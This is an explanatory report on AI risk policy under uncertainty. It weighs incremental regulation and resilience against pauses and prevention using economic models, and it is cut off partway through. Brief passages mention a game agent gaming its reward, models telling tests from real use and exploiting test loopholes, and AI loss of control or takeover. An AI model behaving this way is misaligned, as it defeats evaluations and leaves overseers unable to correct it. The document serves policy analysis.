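# Managing AI risk under uncertainty: incremental regulation and resilience compared with pausing and prevention

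## What are the choices when the size of a risk is unknown?

Governments use laws, standards and public spending to gain the benefits of AI while limiting its harms. Since 2023, much of the policy debate has concerned general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, generating code and answering expert-level science questions. The most capable of these are called frontier models. Governments have to decide what to do about them before anyone knows how much damage they might cause. Their options fall into two broad groups. The first accepts some risk and relies on incremental regulation (narrow rules, adopted step by step and revised as evidence arrives) and resilience (a society's capacity to withstand harm, limit it and recover). The second aims at prevention, which means stopping the most dangerous capabilities from being developed or from reaching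 people who would abuse them, if necessary by halting frontier development temporarily or permanently.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, calls the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. For governments, acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

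### Four kinds of risk

In an accident, a system fails although everybody involved means well. For example, the American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. Old records contained that information, but doctors would not yet have prescribed antibiotics for sepsis that nobody had noticed.

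Misuse needs a person who wants to do harm. Someone planning to break into a company can have a model gather an employee's public posts and write a persuasive email based on them. Each request looks like ordinary marketing work, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines them, which the model cannot detect.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. The usual example is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Power and resources help with almost any goal, including this one, so the AI acquires them and eventually uses up what people need to live. Nothing on that scale has happened. A similar but harmless fault occurred in a boat-racing computer game, where developers trained an agent to score points and it learned to circle one spot, hitting the same targets repeatedly without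 finishing the race.

Slow social harms, such as job losses in particular occupations, declining public trust, and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, have no single moment of failure. A handful of firms could come to own the models that everyone else's products depend on without this ever making the news. Responsibility for these harms is also hard to assign. Investigators can usually trace the fault in a car crash, but researchers still dispute how much the algorithms that choose what social media users see are to blame for the many ills attributed to them.

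Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count both accidents and loss of control as malfunctions. Separating accidents from loss of control helps in choosing a policy, because a hospital can withdraw a faulty tool, but withdrawal by definition no longer works once control is lost.

### Why experts dispute the size

An insurer can price car accidents because a great many have happened, and a poker player can calculate odds because the rules are fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe offers neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model, so forecasters fall back on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They call loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers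 in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and more measurement settled which. The comparison works only if research can settle the question about AI before a catastrophe happens, which advocates of pausing and prevention doubt.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts the participants in this argument into three camps:

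- "Mirage": today's systems are overhyped and will stay limited. The dangers to watch are fraud, wasted investment and products put to work before they are ready. The natural comparison is cryptocurrency.
- "Normal technology": AI is powerful in the way that steam and electricity were, and its effects will arrive over decades as institutions reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave this camp its name.
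- "Autonomous power": current systems may lead, within years, to systems far more capable than people, which their makers may be unable to control. Here the comparisons are with biological evolution and pandemics.

More data will not easily settle the dispute between the camps, because they disagree about what counts as evidence. Some analysts extrapolate from benchmarks, the standardised tests of what a model can do. Others put more weight on how slowly hospitals and banks adopt AI. Many in the third camp think it is a mistake to wait for direct evidence of the worst outcomes, because those outcomes could happen before the evidence appears.

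The technology under dispute also keeps changing. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour at the start of 2026, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

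Testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. Scores can mislead even without these problems. The Federation of American Scientists points out that answering virology questions well does not show that a model can help someone through harmful laboratory work. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had not measured the size of that risk.

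### From the market to a ban

The policy options range from almost no intervention to outright prohibition. They differ in what they target and when they take effect.

| Policy | What it acts on | When |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving matters to the market | A developer's sales, reputation and exposure to lawsuits | Mostly after harm |
| Transparency rules | What developers must disclose about their models and failures | Before and after release |
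| Testing | The behaviour of a particular model | Before release, and again in use |
| Licensing | Who may build or distribute powerful models | Before the work or the sale begins |
| Pacing | The speed at which capabilities grow | During development |
| Pause | All training or release of more capable models, by one developer or by all | Before the next capability appears or spreads, for a limited time |
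| Permanent ban | A whole class of systems | Before the systems exist, with no end date |

Self-driving cars provide the best case for leaving safety to the market. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety; Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind; Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that Waymo's safety contributed to its commercial success. But the market did not act alone, because regulators could revoke a company's licence. They also list industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, in which companies competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

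Transparency requirements have the widest support. Developers can meet them with little effort, and the information is useful whichever side is right about the size of the risk, but disclosure alone doesn't stop a dangerous release. Mandatory testing can block a release, though its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

Serious disagreement begins with licensing, a form of nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of actors who can obtain a powerful capability. Narayanan and Kapoor object that malicious actors will ignore the licence, that falling training costs will put more and more people beyond its reach, and that licensed firms will gain market power, which feeds the slow social harms. They also question its legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The Federation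 of American Scientists, by contrast, recommends delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while defenders put AI to use.

Pacing, a pause and a ban all restrict the growth of AI capabilities, but they differ in how completely they stop it and for how long. Pacing slows growth so that safety work can keep up. A pause stops it temporarily, so supporters need to explain what people will do with the time and what will end the pause. Supporters of a ban don't need to explain this, but a ban gives up the benefits along with the danger. For rival countries to join in any of the three, they also need terms that let each verify the other's compliance.

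All seven policies in the table affect the companies that make AI. Resilience is not in the table because it mainly involves defenses elsewhere, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them, or the checks a laboratory supplier runs before shipping dangerous material. A government can combine resilience with any of the seven policies.

### Acting before harm and acting after it

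In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) sort these measures into four approaches, based on whether a measure takes effect before or after harm and whether it lets a technology go ahead by default.

Risk analysis is a permissive approach that regulators use before harm occurs. They estimate the danger from available data and reduce it to an acceptable level. This suits a new chemical, which laboratories can test. When data are thin, the estimates depend more on assumptions. Risk estimates for dioxins and furans have differed 1,600-fold, even though they were drawn from the same experiments.

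Precaution also acts beforehand, by holding a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. Marchant and Stevens would apply it to research that makes the H5N1 influenza virus more contagious, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. They object that precaution is usually applied without considering what people lose by going without a technology. In its most extreme form it also blocks learning, because people find out little about a product that can't be sold.

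Under liability, courts make whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. This approach deals with real injuries and compensates the injured, and Marchant and Stevens think it is right for crashes of self-driving cars. It fails when nobody can prove the cause. Someone whose lungs were damaged by carbon nanotubes, microscopic fibres found in many products, would have to identify the manufacturer and produce scientific evidence that scarcely existed in 2017, and the company would have to still be in business decades later. Money also can't make up for some injuries, such as the illnesses asbestos caused in hundreds of thousands of workers.

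Resilience lets the technology proceed and limits the damage when something goes wrong. An electricity network is more resilient to storms if fewer households lose power or the company reconnects them faster. People prepare in advance, through monitoring, back-up systems, stockpiles or a switch that disables a product, but these measures take effect only once harm has begun.

Under this scheme, mandatory testing is a kind of risk analysis, a licence or a pause is precaution, and leaving matters to the market means relying on liability. Marchant and Stevens favour a mixture of approaches and argue that strong resilience reduces the need for precaution. AI was their example of a technology best suited to resilience. They thought the danger from a superintelligent system was too "diffuse and distant" to justify forgoing the benefits, and they proposed monitoring and kill switches. Narayanan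 and Kapoor adopted their conclusion about resilience in 2025.

That placement depends on a reading of the facts as they stood in 2017. Marchant and Stevens accept that the case for acting in advance is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible, which is why they put the influenza research under precaution. Anyone who thinks loss of control is both likely and irreversible can accept their whole scheme and put AI, or at least frontier AI, under precaution too. A kill switch is a sound remedy for accidents, but it may no longer work once control has been lost.

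### Slow law and early ignorance

Two further difficulties affect every choice of timing. The first is that law changes more slowly than technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The term does not refer to pacing as a policy, although slowing the technology is one conceivable answer to the problem. *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018) traces part of the delay to administrative law, which in most countries requires agencies to follow long and burdensome procedures every time they change course.

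Regulation of faked pornography lagged behind the technology. In 2017, members of Reddit forums began using AI to make sexual videos of people without their consent. Attempts to regulate the practice did not emerge until 2019. By then, according to Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson's *AI is moving fast* (The Conversation, 2025), the methods had changed and the new rules were too rigid to cover them. Rules also varied from state to state. An analysis of more than 95,000 deepfake videos online found that 98% were pornographic.

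Governments have responded to the pacing problem in different ways. Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025) contrast precaution in the European Union with market oversight in the United States, a flexible hybrid in Britain and state control in China. A proposal in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, would have legislators pass laws now that come into force automatically if AI has a specified effect. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators have more time than the pace of new models suggests, because harm comes from use and use spreads slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider slow regulation a problem. Their argument applies fairly well to accidents in hospitals, but it offers little reassurance about a single attacker, who can use a new capability without first reorganising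 an institution.

The second difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, would remain even if parliaments could legislate overnight. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can easily redirect it but do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter them, are an extreme case because no one can recall the copies.

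Early rules can also target the wrong risk. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried about passengers suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. They argue that waiting also shapes what society becomes. In their view, governments get more than one attempt because they can legislate, watch the results and amend the law, and amendment is part of good regulation. Collingridge similarly recommended keeping decisions decentralised and the consequences of mistakes small, learning quickly, and avoiding technologies that can't be managed this way.

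This simplest case for incremental regulation has two weak points. The first is political, since, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit, agreement on rules is so hard to win that institutions tend to keep the ones they have. The second is that trial and error works only if society can survive the errors and learn of them in time. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask of any proposal whether evidence that could change their minds is likely to come before the harm or benefit is locked in. It often is for accidents, but supporters of incremental regulation and supporters of a pause disagree about whether it is for loss of control, and much of their dispute stems from this disagreement.

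### Why climate policy is the usual comparison

People turn to climate change most often as a precedent because it is also global, arises from many interacting systems, and has effects that scientists can estimate only with a margin of uncertainty. Governments have spent three decades on mitigation, which means cutting the emissions that cause warming, and on adaptation, which means changing society so that warming does less harm. These correspond roughly to prevention and resilience in AI. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), subtitled "From Climate to AI", recommends combining the two wherever people are likely to evade a rule or turn against it. Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson, in The Conversation, recommend climate governance as a model for AI because it has kept the world's attention on an uncertain danger and given countries a place to argue about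 who should do what. They concede that it has not yet been shown to meaningfully reduce emissions, and that it has suffered throughout from loopholes, policy reversals and political gridlock.

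## How should one decide when the probabilities are disputed?

Economists usually start from expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A bet that wins 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 9 − 5, or 4, so someone who can place many such bets should keep placing them. This method fits AI badly because experts dispute the probabilities and nobody gets to place the bet many times. The simplest calculations also treat the decision as now or never, although a government can often wait and learn more. In the 1970s, economists studying the preservation of wild land worked out how to include the option of waiting.

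### The value of waiting

Suppose a government could clear a forest for farmland. It knows roughly what the crops will earn, but not whether the forest's plants hold valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest cannot be undone, but if the government waits, it can still clear the forest after biologists have studied the plants. Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that keeping such a choice open until more is known has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry described the same effect that year. This value is now called option value.

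Delaying an action has option value only when the action is hard to undo, its consequences are uncertain, and there is a chance to learn more about them. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing if no one can resolve the uncertainty. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that financial economists had reached an equivalent idea by studying companies that can postpone building a factory. A company gains from postponing only because it can learn about future prices before it builds.

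Irreversible actions can still be right. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that people then weigh those reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference waiting can make. The figures are illustrative, not estimates about AI. Suppose deploying a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but, with probability p, also causes an irreversible harm of 100. If the government waits one period, it learns whether the technology is safe and deploys it only if it is.

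Deploying now is worth 20 − 100p. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit and is worth 10(1 − p), because the government gains 10 if the technology is safe and nothing if it isn't. A government that considered only deploying now or never would deploy whenever p was below 0.20. If it can also wait, it should deploy now only if p is below about 0.11, where the two values are equal. Between 0.11 and 0.20, deploying now would still do more good than harm on average, but waiting would do better. At p = 0.15, deploying now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 8.5. The OECD measures option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice, which here is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5.

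This is the basic case for a pause. The table keeps p at 0.15 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Deploy now | Wait | Strategy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8.5 | Pause |
| Only use reveals the harm | 5 | 0 | Incremental regulation, with close monitoring of use |
| Resilience cuts the harm to 40 | 14 | 8.5 | Resilience |
| A rival deploys anyway with probability q, and everyone shares the harm | 5 | 8.5 − 15q | Pause if q is below 0.23; otherwise deployment, or an agreement that lowers q |

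If the harm can be discovered only through use, a government learns nothing by waiting. Deploying for the one remaining period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the government would never deploy, and waiting therefore has a value of zero.

Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing, but they ask how much is needed. An oil company can find out whether a seabed holds oil by drilling a few exploratory wells. In the example, suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale shows whether the technology is safe and risks only a tenth of the harm. The trial yields 1 in the first period, and full deployment yields 10 in the second if the technology is safe. At p = 0.15, this plan is worth 1 + 8.5 − 1.5 = 8, nearly as much as waiting for free information. But if even the small trial risks the whole harm of 100, the plan is worth −5.5. Staged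 release therefore suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from a faulty hospital tool, but it doesn't suit an open-weight model or one that could escape control during the trial.

Resilience has a large effect in the example. At p = 0.15, cutting the harm from 100 to about 77 is enough to make deploying as good as waiting. If resilience cuts the harm to 40, deploying is better for any p below 0.33. These figures leave out the cost of resilience and hold only if the defenses work against the harm in question.

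A rival weakens the case for waiting unilaterally, because the government gives up the benefit and may suffer the harm anyway. With q at 0.5, waiting is worth only 1. If an agreement lowered q to 0.1, waiting would be worth 7, so the rival also makes a reliable agreement valuable. The example holds q fixed, but real rivals react to one another.

The example also assumes that waiting always reveals the truth. If waiting reveals it with probability r, then waiting is worth 8.5r, which is more than deploying is worth only when r is above 0.59. Someone who wants a pause in order to learn therefore has to believe that research during the pause will probably settle the question.

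Opponents of regulation also appeal to option value. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, reports the view of a critic, McGinnis, that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about its existential risks. Critics conclude that governments should postpone regulation until regulators know more. The OECD finds the same conflict in climate policy, where postponing action avoids spending that governments could never recover but allows irreversible warming to build up. The argument therefore favours whichever side can show that the other's mistake would be harder to undo. Governments can repeal a rule, although institutions tend to keep the rules they have, but they can't recall an open-weight model and may not be able to regain a lead lost to a rival.

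### How people learn about harm

Economists who study AI disagree about whether delay is worthwhile, largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns of the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that this learning comes with time alone. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have harmful uses, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy in the model is to adopt it first where it could do least damage and in more dangerous sectors later.

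Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology then cannot switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. A more promising technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its capabilities. A short delay also loses less of the benefit when growth is faster, since more of the benefit lies in the future. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

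This supports slow adoption, but not a pause in training AI models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, the technology keeps improving at a fixed rate while most sectors wait, and it does no harm until somebody uses it. They recommend taxing use, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors, an approach they compare to the high-risk categories in the proposed EU AI Act. In this report's terms, that is incremental regulation. They concede that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

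Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes "lab learning", which comes with time alone, from learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm rises with adoption. Suppose, again for illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, causes damage of 4. Over one period, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If there is a second period and AI can be withdrawn, that threshold rises to 40%, because using AI in the first period shows whether to continue.

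If adoption is irreversible, a planner who would adopt without the chance to learn should hold back somewhat when learning is possible, while one who would refuse may do better to allow a little adoption in order to learn. Delay makes most sense in the model when adoption is irreversible and the harm can be found in a laboratory.

Gans doubts that laboratories can find every important harm, because people change their behaviour once they have a technology. Generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, but over several years it might also give them new, personalised ways to learn. A test before release would miss much of this. His argument is persuasive for slow social harms but weaker for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, where people want to discover the danger before it happens. Tests for those dangers are also flawed, which is a reason both to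 improve them and to learn from use.

He also finds that resilience can reduce the value of learning by doing. If society can limit the damage, it gains less from discovering the damage early. So heavy investment in defenses can weaken one reason for rapid deployment, even though it makes deployment less dangerous.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model (*Technology Speed Limits*, 2026), people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. A firm decides how fast to scale up. It may know more than the regulator, but it gives too little weight to harm or stands to gain too much from success. The regulator's best response is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that changes as public evidence arrives. The cap equals the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

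"Best" here means that the cap gives the highest guaranteed result, whatever the firm may privately know. A firm that stays below the cap values caution more than the gains from going faster. Since the firm is more willing than society to gamble, society would want that caution too. A speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want at every later stage. The result assumes that a regulator can measure the scale of a technology and enforce the cap, and it does not specify where the cap should be. It supports pacing in principle, but a regulator who thinks the danger is small could set the cap too high to slow anyone down.

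Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. More powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026, and building them had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is some evidence about the risk, but a good outcome doesn't prove the decision was wise. In the example, deployment at p = 0.15 is worse than waiting, even though it turns out well 85% of the time.

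### What extra time buys

A pause can also give researchers time to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this for a company that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. The company runs a risk each month it operates a powerful model, and a further risk each time it advances to a stronger one. Spreading the same advances over more months adds to the operating risk without reducing the risk from advancing, so delay helps only if researchers use the extra time to make the models safer.

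The regulator in the model promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will come more than a year late, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. Gan takes his figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without any protection, the risk from operating the final AI model is about 57 times the ceiling. With all computing power devoted to safety, researchers need 2.9 months to halve that risk, so they need at least 17 months to bring it under the ceiling. The deadline allows 30 months in total, which is the 18 months of development plus the one-year delay.

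Some policies can keep both promises, but only if safety research is about as productive as the scenario supposes. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive, no policy can keep both. At 0.69 times, the one policy that works has the company spend a year on safety alone and then follow its original development path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half. The rest goes to safety, so customers get nothing until development ends in month 30. The remaining chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

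These percentages depend on a guess about the productivity of safety research, which, as Gan says, nobody has measured. He assumes that a year's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's estimate of what strict risk limits could do, and sets the productivity to match. He also assumes that the company obeys the rule, and he treats the rival only as a deadline. His model is most useful for showing that supporters of pacing must establish both that the risk of catastrophe is high and that safety researchers can reduce it within the time available.

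### Growth against extinction

The discussion so far has treated harm as a number like any other, but extinction raises the question of how much extra wealth could compensate for a chance of losing everything. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI may both speed up economic growth and end human life. His answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer.

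Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Jones finds that a planner who assumes this could accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for very fast growth. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than this, well-being approaches a ceiling, and the planner becomes much more cautious.

To illustrate, suppose a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 and extinction is worth 0. Under logarithmic utility, multiplying consumption by 55 adds about 4, for a total of 10. The planner would accept up to a 40% chance of extinction for that gain, because a 60% chance of 10 is worth 6. Now suppose utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Life today is still worth 6, and a small increase in consumption adds as much as before, but even infinite wealth can't raise the total above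 7. The planner would then accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, or about 14%.

Jones finds an exception when AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. Even a cautious planner may then accept a considerable risk, because longer lives don't lose their value as extra consumption does. The case for taking the risk therefore depends more on medical benefits than on added wealth. A supporter of a pause can reply that narrower AI systems might deliver much of the medical benefit, a possibility left out when the only choice is between progress and stopping.

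*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that, under logarithmic utility, society would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is compatible with Jones's seemingly opposite result under the same assumption, because Jones compares risky AI with no AI, whereas the 70% is what people who already enjoy abundance would give up to make AI safe. In the arithmetic above, a 10% risk to a life worth 10 is an expected loss of 1, and under logarithmic utility people would give up 63% of their consumption to avoid it. A planner can thus prefer risky AI to none and still want to spend enormous sums on making it safer. That combination favours resilience and safety research, and also pacing if safety research is limited by time.

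Two climate economists disagreed over the same question about the value of wealth and survival. Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that extreme outcomes can dominate the calculation of expected loss. Under a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of extreme losses falls much faster than their size grows, so they add almost nothing to the expected loss. Under a fat-tailed distribution, they can add a great deal. Suppose the chance of losing at least x is 1/x. A loss of at least 1,000 is then ten times rarer than a loss of at least 100, but ten times larger, so losses between 1,000 and 10,000 contribute as much to the expected loss as losses between 100 and 1,000. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, which makes the expected loss infinite.

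Weitzman thought that climate risk has a fat tail because scientists have too little evidence to rule out extreme warming. In his model, society would pay almost anything to avoid it unless the analyst puts a limit on the value of survival, and the amount then depends on that limit.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that this result holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay any sum to remove a tiny chance of a killer asteroid, but no society does this.

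Nordhaus's reply rebuts the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but it doesn't show that unlikely catastrophes are unimportant. For AI, extinction is the worst case most people consider, and if survival has a finite value, the expected loss is finite too. The result still depends on how much people value survival. Someone who counts all the generations that might have lived will find that even a very small probability of extinction outweighs everything else, while someone who counts only people alive today will reach a conclusion closer to Jones's.

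### Precaution without probabilities

The precautionary principle is meant for cases in which nobody can supply a reliable probability. Its weak form holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted this version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. The strong form puts the burden of proof on people who want to carry out a potentially harmful activity. It appears in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998.

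Few people reject the weak form of the precautionary principle, which holds that a government should not demand certainty before it acts. But it rules out little, since it is compatible with transparency rules, mandatory testing or a pause. The strong form would probably bar the release of new frontier models, because no developer can prove that such a model is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids risky steps and every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that holds back a drug until it has conclusive evidence protects some patients but leaves others to die of the disease. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook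 others. For AI, the overlooked dangers might include diseases that go uncured or a less careful country taking the lead.

Sunstein proposes a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them, a government may choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. It should still consider the cost and check whether the precaution creates serious dangers of its own.

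In the deployment example, the worst result of deploying is 20 − 100, or −80, and the worst result of waiting is 0, so the rule recommends waiting however small p is. At p = 0.001, this gives up about half of an expected gain of 20 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand danger, which is why Sunstein considers how much a precaution gives up. If a rival may deploy anyway, the worst result of waiting becomes −100, because the harm can occur without the government getting any of the benefit. The rule then recommends deploying. Sunstein's principle therefore supports a pause only if the pause prevents the catastrophe. A country that paused while its rivals continued would need another justification.

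### Do the probabilities mean anything?

The probabilities are still disputed. Gan's scenario uses 75%, and he lists other estimates alongside it. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. These estimates cover different events and periods, so part of the gap between them isn't disagreement.

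Narayanan and Kapoor think probability estimates of AI catastrophe should not guide policy. They object that there is no record of similar cases and no precise model. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they also argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that she can estimate the chance of rare events. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 20 events whose true chance is 0.01%, almost certainly none of them will happen. She will have overstated every risk a hundredfold, but her score will be almost as good as that of someone who gave the right answer, so nobody can tell from the scores which forecaster to trust about extinction.

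Narayanan and Kapoor offer no probabilities of their own in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, alongside resilience. They warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

The usual reply is that a government acts on a probability even if it refuses to state one. In the example, a government that deploys now is acting as if p were below 0.11. If it has no view about p, it has no reason to think deploying is better than waiting. This reply shows that some judgement is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that anybody's judgement is good. The figure of 0.11 depends on the sizes of the benefit and the harm, which people also dispute, so a decision to deploy doesn't reveal exactly what a government believes.

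The reply does make the disagreement more manageable, because a government needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. In the example, forecasters who say 1% and 10% should both deploy despite their tenfold difference, but one who says 15% should not. The threshold also depends on facts that are easier to investigate than the probability of catastrophe, such as whether tests detect a harm before release, how much damage a defense prevents, and whether inspectors could catch a rival that cheats.

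Narayanan and Kapoor's own position also depends on a judgement about likelihood. They describe the future they predict as the median outcome, and a median forecast doesn't cover the worst tenth of cases. They warn about what a government would lose by taking drastic measures if AI is a normal technology. Before acting on that warning, the government has to decide how seriously to take the possibility that it isn't. Regret tables, which compare how badly each policy could turn out in each scenario, avoid assigning a single probability to this possibility, but somebody still has to choose which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

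## How does incremental regulation of AI work, and what has it achieved?

Incremental regulation lets a government act without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. Legislators begin by requiring developers to disclose what their models can do and how they guard against harm. An agency then collects incident reports and test results. If these include an observation agreed in advance as a trigger, a stricter rule takes effect. If years go by without the expected harm, the agency can relax the rule. Either way, it keeps collecting evidence and later reviews the rule again.

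An incremental law might require developers to report how often their models break into a practice computer network without human help. Once any model succeeded half the time, every later model would need an outside laboratory's approval before release. If banks and power companies repaired the weaknesses that the models exploit, regulators could raise that threshold. People who disagree about AI's dangers could all accept this law, because each side expects the results to prove it right. But the law would fail if developers misreported their results, if the practice network were nothing like a real one, or if the first clear evidence of danger were itself a disaster.

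### Three designs

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific safety measure if a model shows a specific capability. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon without safeguards that block such help and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. In early 2024, Google DeepMind published a framework of this kind, which lists the capabilities the company intends to test for and the extra protections that models with those capabilities might need.

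Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends AI companies' risk management commitments even though many are vague and thinly justified. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they consider only the limited set of failures that could damage a reactor's core. To quantify the weapons risks from AI, assessors would need to know which weapons a model could help with, which people it could help, by how much, and whether safeguards would stop them. They would also need to study models that did not exist when Karnofsky wrote. He thinks mature methods could take decades, which is too long to hold back either the technology or all regulation. He therefore argues that companies should publish rough commitments, try them, and fix what doesn't work, much as they do with software. Critics might do better to ask how often a company revises its framework,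 and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions, than to attack the lack of rigour.

Releasing a safety framework early and improving it later, as companies do with software, suits the parts that can fail harmlessly, such as tests and security drills. A software company soon hears that customers dislike a new feature, but a company with weak safeguards against biological weapons may learn of the weakness only when somebody exploits it. A company can also weaken a voluntary promise when a rival pulls ahead.

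Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, are concerned with governments. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending lavishly on the ability to regulate well later. They start from four premises:

- There is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to handle them.
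- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives.

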